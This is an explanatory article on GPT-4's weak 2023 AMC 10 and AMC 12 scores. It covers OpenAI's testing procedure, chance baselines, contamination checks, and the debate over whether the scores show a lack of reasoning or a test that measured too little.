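# GPT-4's weak AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics scores (2023)

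## The competitions, the test and GPT-4's scores

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published at the same time, gives the model's scores on more than thirty exams written for people, including the American bar exam and three sommelier exams. GPT-4 did about as well as human candidates, or better, on most of these exams. It did much worse on two mathematics competitions for American school students, scoring 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10 and 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12.

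GPT-4 had reached roughly the 89th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the usual American college entrance test, so its low AMC scores needed explaining. Some readers took them as evidence that language models could not reason mathematically, while others thought the test measured too little to settle the matter. Which view was right depends partly on the competitions' questions and on how OpenAI ran the tests.

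### From the AMC to the IMO

The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), began in 1950. The AMC 10 is for students in grade 10 or below who are under 17.5 years old, and the AMC 12 is for students in grade 12 or below who are under 19.5. According to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*, the AMC 10 covers elementary algebra, basic geometry, elementary number theory and elementary probability. The AMC 12 covers the whole high school curriculum, including trigonometry but excluding calculus. Each competition has an A and a B version, with different questions, held on separate dates in November.

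Both papers have 25 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and students get 75 minutes without a calculator. Under the rules in MAA's *2022 AMC 10 A Problems* (2022), a right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns none, so a perfect score is 150.

MAA invites at least the top 2.5 percent of AMC 10 entrants and the top 5 percent of AMC 12 entrants to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The lowest qualifying score on the AMC 10 A in 2022 was 93, according to *aime cutoffs and amc 10 12 awards*, a list kept by the tutoring institute Areteem. AIME entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions, which MAA calls much more difficult than those on the AMC. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, with no options to choose from, so guessing is very unlikely to help.

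About 500 students then sit one of two national olympiads, each of which gives them nine hours to write proofs for six problems. About 60 of the best attend a summer programme, where they take further tests to decide which six will represent the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). IMO contestants write full proofs for six problems over two days, and each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. The AMC is the easiest stage of this selection and has the most contestants. It is also the only stage in which they can pick up points without working anything out.

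### A question from the 2022 AMC 10

The questions on an AMC paper get progressively harder. Question 14 of the November 2022 AMC 10 A, just past the middle of the paper, asks for the number of ways to split the whole numbers from 1 to 14 into seven pairs so that the larger number in each pair is at least twice the smaller. The options are 108, 120, 126, 132 and 144.

No number from 8 to 14 can be the smaller of its pair, since its double would be 16 or more. There are seven such numbers and seven pairs, so each is the larger member of a different pair, and the numbers from 1 to 7 are the smaller members. The remaining task is to match the two groups.

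It pays to start with 7, which has the least freedom. Its partner must be at least 14, which leaves one choice. The number 6 needs a partner of 12 or more, and with 14 gone there are two choices. For 5 the partner must be at least 10, which allows five numbers, less the two already taken, so three choices. For 4 any of the seven larger numbers will do, less the three already taken, so four choices. Three larger numbers are now left, and 3, 2 and 1 can take them in any order, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements. The total is

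1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 6 = 144,

which is option E.

The problem uses no mathematics beyond multiplication. The difficulty is in seeing how the two halves must pair up and in choosing a good order for the count. A student who starts with 1, which can go with anything, soon gets confused. The marking also gives no credit for working, so a solver who reasons correctly to the last step and then slips gets zero, the same as one who misread the question.

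### How OpenAI ran the papers

OpenAI used the 2022 AMC papers. It collected its multiple-choice exams in pairs, adjusted its method on one exam of each pair, and kept the other for a single final run. It did not record whether the AMC papers used in the final runs were A or B versions.

For each question, OpenAI gave the model a few-shot prompt, which opens with solved examples. The examples came from an exam of similar format, and each had a good explanation followed by the correct letter. The one multiple-choice template that OpenAI printed, for an art history exam, has five solved questions before the new one. GPT-4 wrote one explanation (also called chain of thought) for each new question before answering, and OpenAI took the chosen letter from that text and counted it as the model's answer.

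OpenAI sampled these explanations at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At 0 the model always chooses the most likely word, and at 0.3 it usually does, so a second run of the same test could have given somewhat different answers.

OpenAI discovered a bug that had limited the length of the model's responses on the two held-out AMC papers. It fixed the bug and ran the papers again, and the published scores come from the rerun. The art history template caps each explanation at 512 tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI did not state the limit on the AMC papers, either before or after the fix.

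GPT-4 could take in pictures as well as text, and OpenAI tested it with and without the pictures in the questions. In the text-only run, a placeholder with a meaningless file name replaced each picture. Four of the 25 questions on the 2022 AMC 10 A have a figure, and three of those can be solved from the words alone. The other one asks how many ways there are to colour a rectangle cut into five regions, and only the drawing shows how the regions are laid out.

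OpenAI also ran GPT-3.5, an earlier model that could not read images. The procedure differed slightly in that OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 for its answer letter in a separate step, at temperature 0, after the model had written its explanation. OpenAI attributed this difference to mismatched code that it noticed only afterwards, and believed it had minimal effect on the results.

### The scores

A fourth set of figures comes from OpenAI's comparison of the finished GPT-4 with its base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained on human feedback. OpenAI reported those results as percentages of questions answered correctly, 28 percent on the AMC 10 and 20 percent on the AMC 12. The table shows them as points, at 6 points per correct answer.

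| Run | AMC 10 points | AMC 10 right answers | AMC 10 percentile | AMC 12 points | AMC 12 right answers | AMC 12 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with images | 30 | 5 of 25 | 6th–12th | 60 | 10 of 25 | 45th–66th |
| GPT-4, text-only run | 36 | 6 of 25 | 10th–19th | 48 | 8 of 25 | 19th–40th |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 6 of 25 | 10th–19th | 30 | 5 of 25 | 4th–8th |
| GPT-4 base model | 42 | 7 of 25 | none given | 30 | 5 of 25 | none given |
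| Guessing every question (chance score) | 30 | 5 of 25 on average | | 30 | 5 of 25 on average | |
| Answering nothing (blank-paper score) | 37.5 | 0 | | 37.5 | 0 | |

The last two rows follow from the scoring rules. A random guess among five options earns 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 points on average, so 25 guesses earn 30. A blank paper earns 25 × 1.5 = 37.5. GPT-4's 30 on the AMC 10 equals the chance score and is 7.5 points below the score for a blank paper. The text-only run and GPT-3.5 each scored 36, which is also below the blank-paper score. On the AMC 12, GPT-4 scored above both marks in the main run and in the text-only run, while GPT-3.5 and the base model got the chance score.

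Matching the chance score does not establish that the model was guessing, because a solver who got the five easiest questions right and the other twenty wrong would have the same score.

The rule for blanks makes GPT-4's scores harder to compare with people's. A blank is worth more than a blind guess, and guessing after ruling out one of the five options only matches it on average, since 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. In *Mu Alpha Theta members await test results* (2021), a story in the school newspaper West Shore Roar, a mathematics club member explains that she left many AMC 12 B questions blank for the points. GPT-4 got no points from blanks. OpenAI's prompt led it to give a letter every time, and its scores are exactly 6 times its number of right answers. A student who got the same five questions right on the AMC 10 and left the other twenty blank would have scored 60, twice GPT-4's total. On the AMC 12,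 the same approach would have raised the score from 60 to 82.5, though a student has to know which questions they can't answer to get those extra points.

It is also odd that GPT-4 did better on the harder test, the AMC 12. Ellison and Swanson (2019), in *Dynamics of the Gender Gap in High Math Achievement*, compared the two competitions using records from 1999 to 2007. They treated an AMC 10 score and an AMC 12 score as equivalent if both predicted the same AMC 12 result a year later. By that measure, a student's AMC 12 score should be about seven eighths of their AMC 10 score, so a student with 30 on the AMC 10 would be expected to get about 26 on the AMC 12. GPT-4 with images went from 30 to 60 and the text-only run from 36 to 48, whereas GPT-3.5 and the base model scored lower on the AMC 12. The models' ranking also changed between the tests. The base model had the best AMC 10 score of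 the four but tied for the worst on the AMC 12, and GPT-4 with images got one fewer answer right than the text-only run on the AMC 10 but two more on the AMC 12. Each score comes from a single run of 25 questions, so luck could account for a good part of this.

### What the percentiles mean

A percentile ranks a score against those of everyone who took the test. The MAA had not yet published the score distributions for the 2022 papers when OpenAI wrote its report, so OpenAI used the official distributions for the A and B versions of the November 2021 papers.

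Many contestants get the same score, so each score covers a band of percentiles, from the share of contestants who scored lower to the share who scored the same or lower. OpenAI looked up the band for each of GPT-4's scores on the two versions, then reported the lower of the two bottoms and the higher of the two tops. For example, if 60 points had covered the 45th to the 58th percentile on one version and the 52nd to the 66th on the other, the published range would have been the 45th to the 66th. These ranges account for ties and for the difference between the two 2021 papers, but not for the chance that GPT-4 would have scored differently on another run, or for any difference in difficulty between 2021 and 2022. OpenAI warned that the figures were extrapolations and likely had "wide uncertainty".

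There is some evidence that scores were similar in the two years. On Areteem's list, the AMC 10 A score needed for an AIME invitation was 96 in autumn 2021 and 93 in 2022. However, these cutoffs reflect only the strongest few percent of entrants, and GPT-4's AMC 10 score was near the bottom of the distribution.

Ellison and Swanson stress that the students in that distribution chose to enter a contest, so they are not average students. They counted over 200,000 entrants a year to the two competitions, from about 3,000 American high schools. In the years they studied, roughly 50,000 students in their last year of high school took the AMC 12, while about 1.5 million college-bound students took the SAT. AMC and SAT percentiles therefore rank a candidate against very different groups and cannot be compared directly.

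Think Academy, a tutoring company, reports in *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds* that scores averaged about 57 on both AMC 10 papers of 2025, and 64 and 66 on the two AMC 12 papers. If 2022 was similar, GPT-4's 60 on the AMC 12 was close to the score of an ordinary contestant, who is already a keen student of mathematics. But its 30 on the AMC 10 was lower than the score for leaving every question blank.

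### The contamination check

A model may do well on an exam because its training data contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. To check for this, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question and from the training data, picked three 50-character stretches at random from the question, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the data.

The check flagged one of the 25 questions on each AMC paper. GPT-4 with images had got both flagged questions wrong, so leaving them out raised its scores slightly. Five right answers out of 24 scale up to 31 points on the AMC 10, and ten out of 24 to 62 on the AMC 12. The text-only scores rose from 36 to 38 on the AMC 10 and from 48 to 50 on the AMC 12. OpenAI's policy was to report the lower of the scores with and without the flagged questions for each exam, so it published 30 and 60 for GPT-4 with images.

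The check has gaps, most of which OpenAI pointed out. It can miss a match if the wording differs slightly, or flag a false one because of a stock phrase. It ignored the answers, and in some cases the answer options too. It covered the text GPT-4 was first trained on, but not the much smaller dataset used for later training on human feedback, where OpenAI thought a leak was unlikely. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, more than a year before the 2022 papers, though it included a small amount of later material.

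OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams. To improve the model's mathematical reasoning, it did include parts of two datasets in the training data: MATH, a collection of competition problems, and GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Such training, like a student's practice on old papers, would be expected to raise a score. So would any leaked questions that the check missed, which makes them a poor explanation for a score of 30.

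## The case that the scores showed an inability to reason

Those who doubted that GPT-4 could reason did not have to deny that it did well on most exams. Their argument needs the good results as much as the bad ones. At its strongest it has four steps:

1. GPT-4 scored well on exams where a candidate can get by on recall or routine methods.
2. It scored badly where most problems call for an idea the candidate has not met before.
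3. Someone who can reason can put familiar knowledge to use on unfamiliar problems, so a collapse on such problems is a sign that reasoning is missing.
4. GPT-4 had therefore learned the patterns of common problems and had not learned to reason.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about test results, and much of the evidence for them is in OpenAI's own report. Step 3 is harder to establish.

### The contrast with GPT-4's other exams

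GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics. In OpenAI's tests, it correctly answered 92 percent of the grade-school word problems in GSM-8K, up from 57 percent for GPT-3.5. It also earned 4 out of 5 on AP Calculus BC, a university-level course taught in American high schools. Yet it scored only 30 on the AMC 10 and 60 on the AMC 12. Both papers test only school mathematics, so a lack of mathematical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

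GPT-4's programming results also fell as problems got harder. On Leetcode, a website of practice problems for programmers, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. On Codeforces, which hosts programming contests, its rating was 392, below the 5th percentile. That rating is an average over ten recent contests of about six problems each, with 100 simulations of each contest and ten attempts allowed per problem. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which lowered the average because each of those counted as a rating of 0. Its rating on its best single contest was around 1300.

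GPT-4's 92 percent score on GSM-8K should also be discounted somewhat, because the model's training data included part of that set, as well as part of MATH. OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as falling somewhere between what a model new to the test would get and what a model tuned for it would get. This supports the sceptics' case, since GPT-4 had trained on the type of problem it did so well on.

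### The charge of cramming

No critic in 2023 appears to have based the argument that GPT-4 could not reason on the AMC scores in OpenAI's table. Education Next's *GPT-4 Is Still Not Ready to Teach Geometry* cited the AP Calculus result. *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving* (2023), a study of ChatGPT on the Vietnamese school-leaving exam, cited the AMC scores, but it used GPT-3.5's results and mistook percentiles for success rates. It reported success rates of 10 percent on the AMC 10 and 4 percent on the AMC 12, but GPT-3.5 had answered 24 and 20 percent of the questions correctly.

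Ma, Zhang and Zhu made the fullest argument from exam results in *Brain in a Vat* (July 2023). They reprint OpenAI's whole exam table but do not single out the AMC rows. They argue from the pattern across subjects, relying mostly on AGIEval, a collection of English and Chinese exam questions that other researchers had assembled. It includes questions from the gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. The gaokao table shows the percentage of questions GPT-4 got right, with and without written working, beside the average for human candidates.

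| Gaokao subject | Human average | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 64 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| Geography | 65 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Biology | 68 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| Chemistry | 66 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Physics | 71 | 43.5 | 54.5 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 73 | 39.9 | 49.0 |
| Mathematics, fill in the answer | 73 | 11.0 | 16.1 |

Ma and colleagues suspected GPT-4 of a "cramming strategy", meaning that it memorised through repetition without learning to reason. It did best in the subjects where cramming usually works for students. They found the same pattern in JEEBench, a set of questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 scored 43 percent in chemistry but 23 percent in mathematics, or 28 percent when it wrote out its working. Random answers would score about 10 percent.

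The human averages strengthen this argument. Candidates scored between 64 and 73 percent in every subject in the table, so they found the mathematics questions no harder than the history questions and did not share GPT-4's weakness in mathematics.

It is less clear whether training on GSM-8K problems explains GPT-4's 92 percent on that set. GPT-4 had also trained on MATH problems, yet AGIEval reports a score of only 25 percent on MATH even with written working, against a human average of 40. Training on a set's problems can't by itself account for the GSM-8K score if it helped so little on MATH. Written working also raised GPT-4's score on AGIEval's SAT mathematics questions from 72 to 90 percent, and a model that had memorised the answers should not have needed it.

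Further results from OpenAI's contamination check suggest that exposure to the questions did not reliably bring good marks. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, GPT-4 got 64 percent of the flagged questions right and 84 percent of the others. The check flagged 92 percent of the AP English Literature exam, yet GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5, though the matching text there may be only the passage set for discussion. If GPT-4 was cramming, it was learning types of problem and their usual solutions, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary studying than memorizing questions would be.

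### The olympiad problem

Ma and colleagues also challenged a well-known claim about GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that the model could solve a problem at the level of the IMO. They had used a simplified version of Problem 2 from the 2022 olympiad. Ma and colleagues considered the claim "extremely misleading" because the problem had been simplified so much, and they gave GPT-4 the original.

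It asks for every function f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that for each x there is exactly one y with

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

The only answer is f(x) = 1/x. It is easy to check that this function works, since the condition becomes x/y + y/x ≤ 2, which is true only when y = x. The hard part is ruling out all other functions.

One proof begins by calling y the partner of x. The condition is symmetric in x and y, so x is also the partner of y. If they are different numbers, then x is not its own partner, so 2x·f(x) > 2, or f(x) > 1/x. In the same way, f(y) > 1/y. Then x·f(y) + y·f(x) is greater than x/y + y/x, which is at least 2, so the condition fails. So every x is its own partner, and f(x) ≤ 1/x for all x. The number y = 1/f(x) also satisfies the condition, because y·f(x) = 1 and x·f(y) ≤ x/y = x·f(x) ≤ 1. Since x has only one partner, y must be x, so f(x) = 1/x.

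GPT-4 also tried to show that each x is its own partner. It first argued that the sum must be exactly 2, because otherwise one could increase y slightly and the condition would still hold. That assumes f is continuous, which is not given. It then wrote the equation x·f(y) + y·f(x) = 2 again with the two terms swapped, and concluded that the terms must be equal. This does not follow, since 3 + 5 = 5 + 3 even though 3 and 5 are different.

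GPT-4 ended with the right function, but Ma and colleagues judged its proof completely wrong. The answer would have earned full marks on a multiple-choice exam. Most people who can reason could not prove this result either, so the failure alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 could not reason. The swapped terms are stronger evidence, because a good school student would see that nothing follows from them.

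### Arkoudas's 21 problems

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Arkoudas bases his case entirely on GPT-4's blunders on easy material. He concentrates on deduction, in which the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and he holds that reasoning means deriving the right answer "for the right reasons", which a multiple-choice score can't show. He also distrusts contamination checks like OpenAI's, because they can miss a reworded copy of a question. He therefore made up most of his 21 problems, altered the rest to make them less recognisable, and questioned GPT-4 about its answers. GPT-4 did not solve any of the problems.

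One problem lists eleven whole numbers, all even, and asks how many subsets add up to 37. A sum of even numbers is always even, so the answer is zero. GPT-4 answered four, and when Arkoudas asked for the subsets, it gave ones containing 9, 21, 27 and 35, which were not on the list.

Another problem describes six points joined by twelve lines and asks for each point to be coloured red or green so that no two joined points share a colour. No such colouring exists. GPT-4 wrongly stated that every point was joined to every other, and in the same answer offered a two-colour solution. Yet when Arkoudas asked about networks in which every point is joined to every other, it correctly replied that they need as many colours as they have points. GPT-4 could state the fact it needed but had not used it, as step 4 of the sceptics' argument would lead one to expect.

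Arkoudas expected two objections. The first was that people also make mistakes. He replied that a careless or tired person corrects a slip once it is discovered, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat its errors under questioning, which suggested to him that it lacked basic concepts such as logical entailment. The second was that he had cherry-picked his examples. He replied that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car need not be impressed by the other three.

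Arkoudas's tyre comparison works against one of the two claims he set out to refute, that GPT-4 reasoned well enough for engineers or doctors to depend on it. It is weaker against the other, that GPT-4 reasoned about as well as an average person. Judging that claim would require knowing how average people do on the 21 problems and how often GPT-4 succeeds on others of the same difficulty, and Arkoudas gives neither figure. He grants GPT-4 "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance", but adds that if a person had made the same mistakes, he would attribute any good answers to something like memorisation or cheating, an approach that counts failures against the model without giving it credit for successes.

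### Davis and Aaronson's 105 problems

In the summer of 2023, the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems in mathematics and science, which they had written before testing began. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins on math* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) reports both successes and failures. The two disagreed about the technology; Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave from his university to work at the company.

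GPT-4 used either the Wolfram Alpha plug-in, a calculation service with a large store of scientific data, or the Code Interpreter plug-in, which let it write and run Python programs. The results therefore do not reflect GPT-4 alone, but they are more informative about its reasoning because the tools make arithmetic errors matter less.

Davis wrote two of the three sets. "Arbitrary Numerical" has laborious calculations about invented situations, and "Calculation-Free" has questions that a person with a map or basic knowledge can answer without pencil and paper. Aaronson wrote the third, "Motivated Numerical", which has questions a curious person might ask, such as how long someone falling into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would have left.

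| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | close to 0 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | close to 0 |

GPT-4 was strongest on problems that a single formula could solve. It was often weak on problems that people would solve by picturing the situation, or that combined several kinds of calculation. With either the Wolfram Alpha or the Code Interpreter plug-in, it found the probability that a random point in a 100-dimensional box with sides of length 100 lies within 1 unit of the boundary. Each coordinate has a 98 percent chance of being more than 1 unit from both ends, so the answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But with both plug-ins it wrongly answered that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake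 Michigan could not live 100 miles apart. On eight questions about what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse, it got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter.

Davis and Aaronson's results give the sceptics some of their best evidence, because the problems were new and GPT-4 could leave the arithmetic to other software. With Wolfram Alpha, it got no credit on 23 of the Arbitrary Numerical problems. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those failures to misunderstanding the problem or analysing it wrongly, though they called it "reckless anthropomorphism" to apply such labels to a machine. They also reported successes that recall does not easily explain. On one problem GPT-4 found a more elegant solution than Davis's own, and on another it allowed for a consideration he had missed.

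Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson warned that their test sets were too small and haphazard for statistical conclusions, and that even a perfect score would not show that a system "understands" the subject. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson compared GPT-4 to an enthusiastic B or B+ student. A reader replied that many of the problems came down to recalling facts and plugging in numbers, and that LSAT logic questions would be a better test. Aaronson answered that GPT-4 had scored around the 88th percentile on the LSAT overall and had apparently done well on the logic questions too.

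AGIEval's breakdown of GPT-4's LSAT results, which Ma and colleagues reproduce, shows a clear weakness in deduction on questions that need hardly any mathematics. GPT-4 got only 34 percent on analytical reasoning, where candidates work out which arrangements a set of rules allows. It got 88 percent on reading comprehension and 86 percent on logical reasoning, which tests the analysis of short arguments. The human average was 56 percent on all three.

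Davis ran the 105 problems again in 2024 on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. According to *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), o1-preview got 24 of the 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems right, 48 of the 53 Calculation-Free ones and 18 of the 20 Motivated Numerical ones. Most of the remaining errors were on spatial problems, and most of the errors in the Calculation-Free set were on the eclipse questions. The problems and answers had been online since 2023, so contamination may have helped. Even so, the gains make it hard to argue that GPT-4's failures showed a limit on language models in general, though they don't establish whether GPT-4 itself could reason. Later reasoning models improved much further.

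### Absent or unreliable?

In step 3 of the argument, reasoning is something a system either has or lacks. But a solver that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and fails a problem if any step is wrong, would solve 73 percent of three-step problems, 25 percent of 13-step problems and 7 percent of 25-step problems. The step counts are hypothetical, but these rates are close to GPT-4's 76, 26 and 7 percent on Leetcode's easy, medium and hard problems. One would expect a steep fall on hard problems from an unreliable reasoner as well as from a system that doesn't reason at all.

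*Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the American Mathematical Society, says that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems. That is compatible with GPT-4's score of 92 percent on GSM-8K, which still means about one wrong answer in twelve.

The AMC 12 result also counts against the stronger claim. GPT-4 got ten of the 25 questions right, and someone guessing at random would do at least that well less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, since the text-only run got eight right, and a guesser would match or beat that about 11 percent of the time. But if GPT-4 failed whenever a problem needed a new idea, it should have done no better on the AMC 12 than on the easier AMC 10, and it got twice as many questions right. A sceptic could answer that more of the AMC 12 questions can be solved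 with a standard formula, such as one from trigonometry. Checking that would require question-by-question results, which OpenAI did not publish.

How much the scores can prove also depends on how reasoning is defined. Ma and colleagues identify it with "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought as opposed to quick association. System 2 is a process, and a test score is only indirect evidence of the process behind it. Davis and Aaronson do not define reasoning. They consider only what the system could and could not solve, and conclude that its ability was partial and uneven.

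Arkoudas reaches the harshest verdict, but under his definition of reasoning the AMC scores are very weak evidence either way. A bad argument can lead to the correct choice, as it led to the correct function in the olympiad problem, and a sound argument with one slip at the end earns no points. Applying his standard would require reading the explanations GPT-4 wrote for its AMC answers, which OpenAI's report does not include.

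## The case that the test measured too little

The other reading of the AMC scores is that the test was at fault. It combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that GPT-4 answered too few questions for its scores to mean much, so the 30 and 60 could easily have been different by chance. The second is that OpenAI's procedure kept GPT-4 from showing all it could do. A thousand-question test would have removed most of the luck, but it would not have fixed a procedure that held GPT-4 back.

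### How much could be luck

Someone who guesses on all 25 questions gets 5 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2. About four guessers in five get between 3 and 7 right. Every AMC 10 result that OpenAI published for GPT-4, its base model and GPT-3.5 is in that range, so those results give no basis for ranking the models. A guesser would match or beat GPT-4's ten right answers on the AMC 12 only about 1.7 percent of the time, but would match or beat its combined 15 out of 50 on the two papers about 6 percent of the time.

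A score from one paper is also only a rough guide to how the model would do on others like it. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true success rates they knew. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval,

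(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For GPT-4 it runs from 9 to 39 percent on the AMC 10 and from 23 to 59 percent on the AMC 12. At 6 points per right answer, that is 13 to 59 points on the AMC 10 and 35 to 89 on the AMC 12.

These intervals are probably a little too wide, because the formula treats all the questions as equally hard. A solver who always got the ten easiest questions right and the rest wrong would get the same score on every run. Even the top of the AMC 10 interval is only about what the average contestant scored in 2025, and far below the 93 points that earned an AIME invitation in 2022. Bad luck could have lowered GPT-4's score from ordinary to terrible, but a strong solver would be very unlikely to score that low.

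Luck can also explain why GPT-4 did better on the harder exam. If 15 right answers were scattered at random over two exams of 25 questions each, they would split at least as unevenly as 5 and 10 about 22 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious for small samples. They prefer a Bayesian comparison that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, which gives a 93 percent probability that GPT-4's underlying success rate was higher on the AMC 12. However, that starting point does not account for people finding the AMC 12 harder, and allowing for this would lower the probability.

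The two papers may also have had questions in common. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the four AMC papers of November 2024 contained 78 different questions, so each matching AMC 10 and AMC 12 shared about 11. If OpenAI used a matching pair with the same overlap, and GPT-4 got two of the shared questions right both times, then it got 3 of the other 14 questions right on the AMC 10 and 8 of 14 on the AMC 12. The figure from Fisher's test would drop from 22 to about 12 percent, which is still no reason to look for a special explanation. The better AMC 12 score is also weak evidence that GPT-4 could handle problems needing new ideas.

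### The base model and the finished model

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model shows how much such scores can change. After training on human feedback, the model got one fewer question right on the AMC 10 (24 percent, down from 28) and three more on the AMC 12 (32 percent, up from 20). Scores on other exams rose or fell by similar amounts. The AP Microeconomics multiple-choice score fell from 90 to 77 percent, a loss of four answers out of 30, while the AP Chemistry score rose from 58 to 72 percent. The average over all the exams barely changed, from 73.7 to 74.0 percent, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially altered the model's abilities.

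If that is right, most of the change in scores on single exams was noise. The training could also have helped in some subjects and hurt in others, and only repeated runs would show which explanation is correct. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small open models the same 40 questions from the 2023 AMC twenty times each. Scores varied by up to 13 percentage points when only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, changed. They advise averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

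GPT-4's scores probably varied less than those Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, because OpenAI used a temperature of 0.3 and they used 0.8. Averaging repeated runs would also have solved only part of the problem. Ten runs on one exam show how a model does on those 25 questions, but it might have done better or worse on another exam.

### Short working, one attempt and no blanks

If a poor testing procedure lowered the scores, averaging would not correct the error. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers obtained the model's answers. For similar reasons, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its results as a lower bound on what the models could do with more elaborate methods.

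OpenAI described most of its configuration and had adjusted its method on a companion exam, which makes a badly chosen prompt less likely. But GPT-4 may have had too little room to write. The 512-token cap in OpenAI's sample prompt allows roughly 380 words of ordinary English, and fewer if the solution includes formulas. A full answer to the pairing problem from the 2022 AMC 10 takes about 200 words. If the AMC rerun had a similar cap, GPT-4 had enough room for a clean solution but much less to try one approach, see it fail and start another.

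Aggarwal and Welleck studied this kind of limit in *L1* (2025) by training a small reasoning model to keep to a set length. Words that signal self-correction or checking were about twice as frequent in its 4,096-token answers as in its 512-token ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tighter limits lowered the scores of three small reasoning models on AMC questions, partly because the models reached the limit before they finished.

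Unlike GPT-4, all of those models had learned to write at length. A higher cap does not help a model that stops after 300 words. Length alone did not explain L1's advantage either, since it competed with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model without such training, when both wrote equally short answers. The most direct evidence for GPT-4 would be its AMC scores from before OpenAI fixed the bug that had cut its responses short, but OpenAI did not publish them.

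The credit for blank answers is a smaller matter. To gain from it, a model must be able to estimate fairly well how likely its answers are to be right. OpenAI found that the base model's stated confidence closely matched how often it was right, at least on a general-knowledge test, but training on human feedback weakened the match. The finished GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong", so it might have answered many questions that it should have left blank.

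### Choosing among a hundred attempts

The best evidence that a model built on GPT-4 could do better on the AMC came from OpenAI, two months after GPT-4's release. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used one model to generate many solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, to select among them. They started both from the GPT-4 base model and trained them further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. They also trained the first model to put each step on a new line.

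To train the verifier, people marked each step in solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most were wrong solutions that an earlier version of the verifier had rated highly, because those mistakes were the most useful to correct. The verifier learned from the labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct.

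The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so a single bad step is enough to make the score low. Ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.05, the product falls to about 0.04. The system submits the solution with the highest score.

Lightman and colleagues compared this with a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right, and with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. They tested all three on exams released after the training data was collected. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right with 100 attempts per question.

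| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Verifier trained on final answers | Verifier trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and AMC 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |

A score of 53.2 percent would be worth about 80 points on a full AMC paper. GPT-4's text-only run answered 28 percent of the questions correctly across its two papers, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The two verifiers differed by only three or four questions on the AMC, too few to show that labelling steps helped there.

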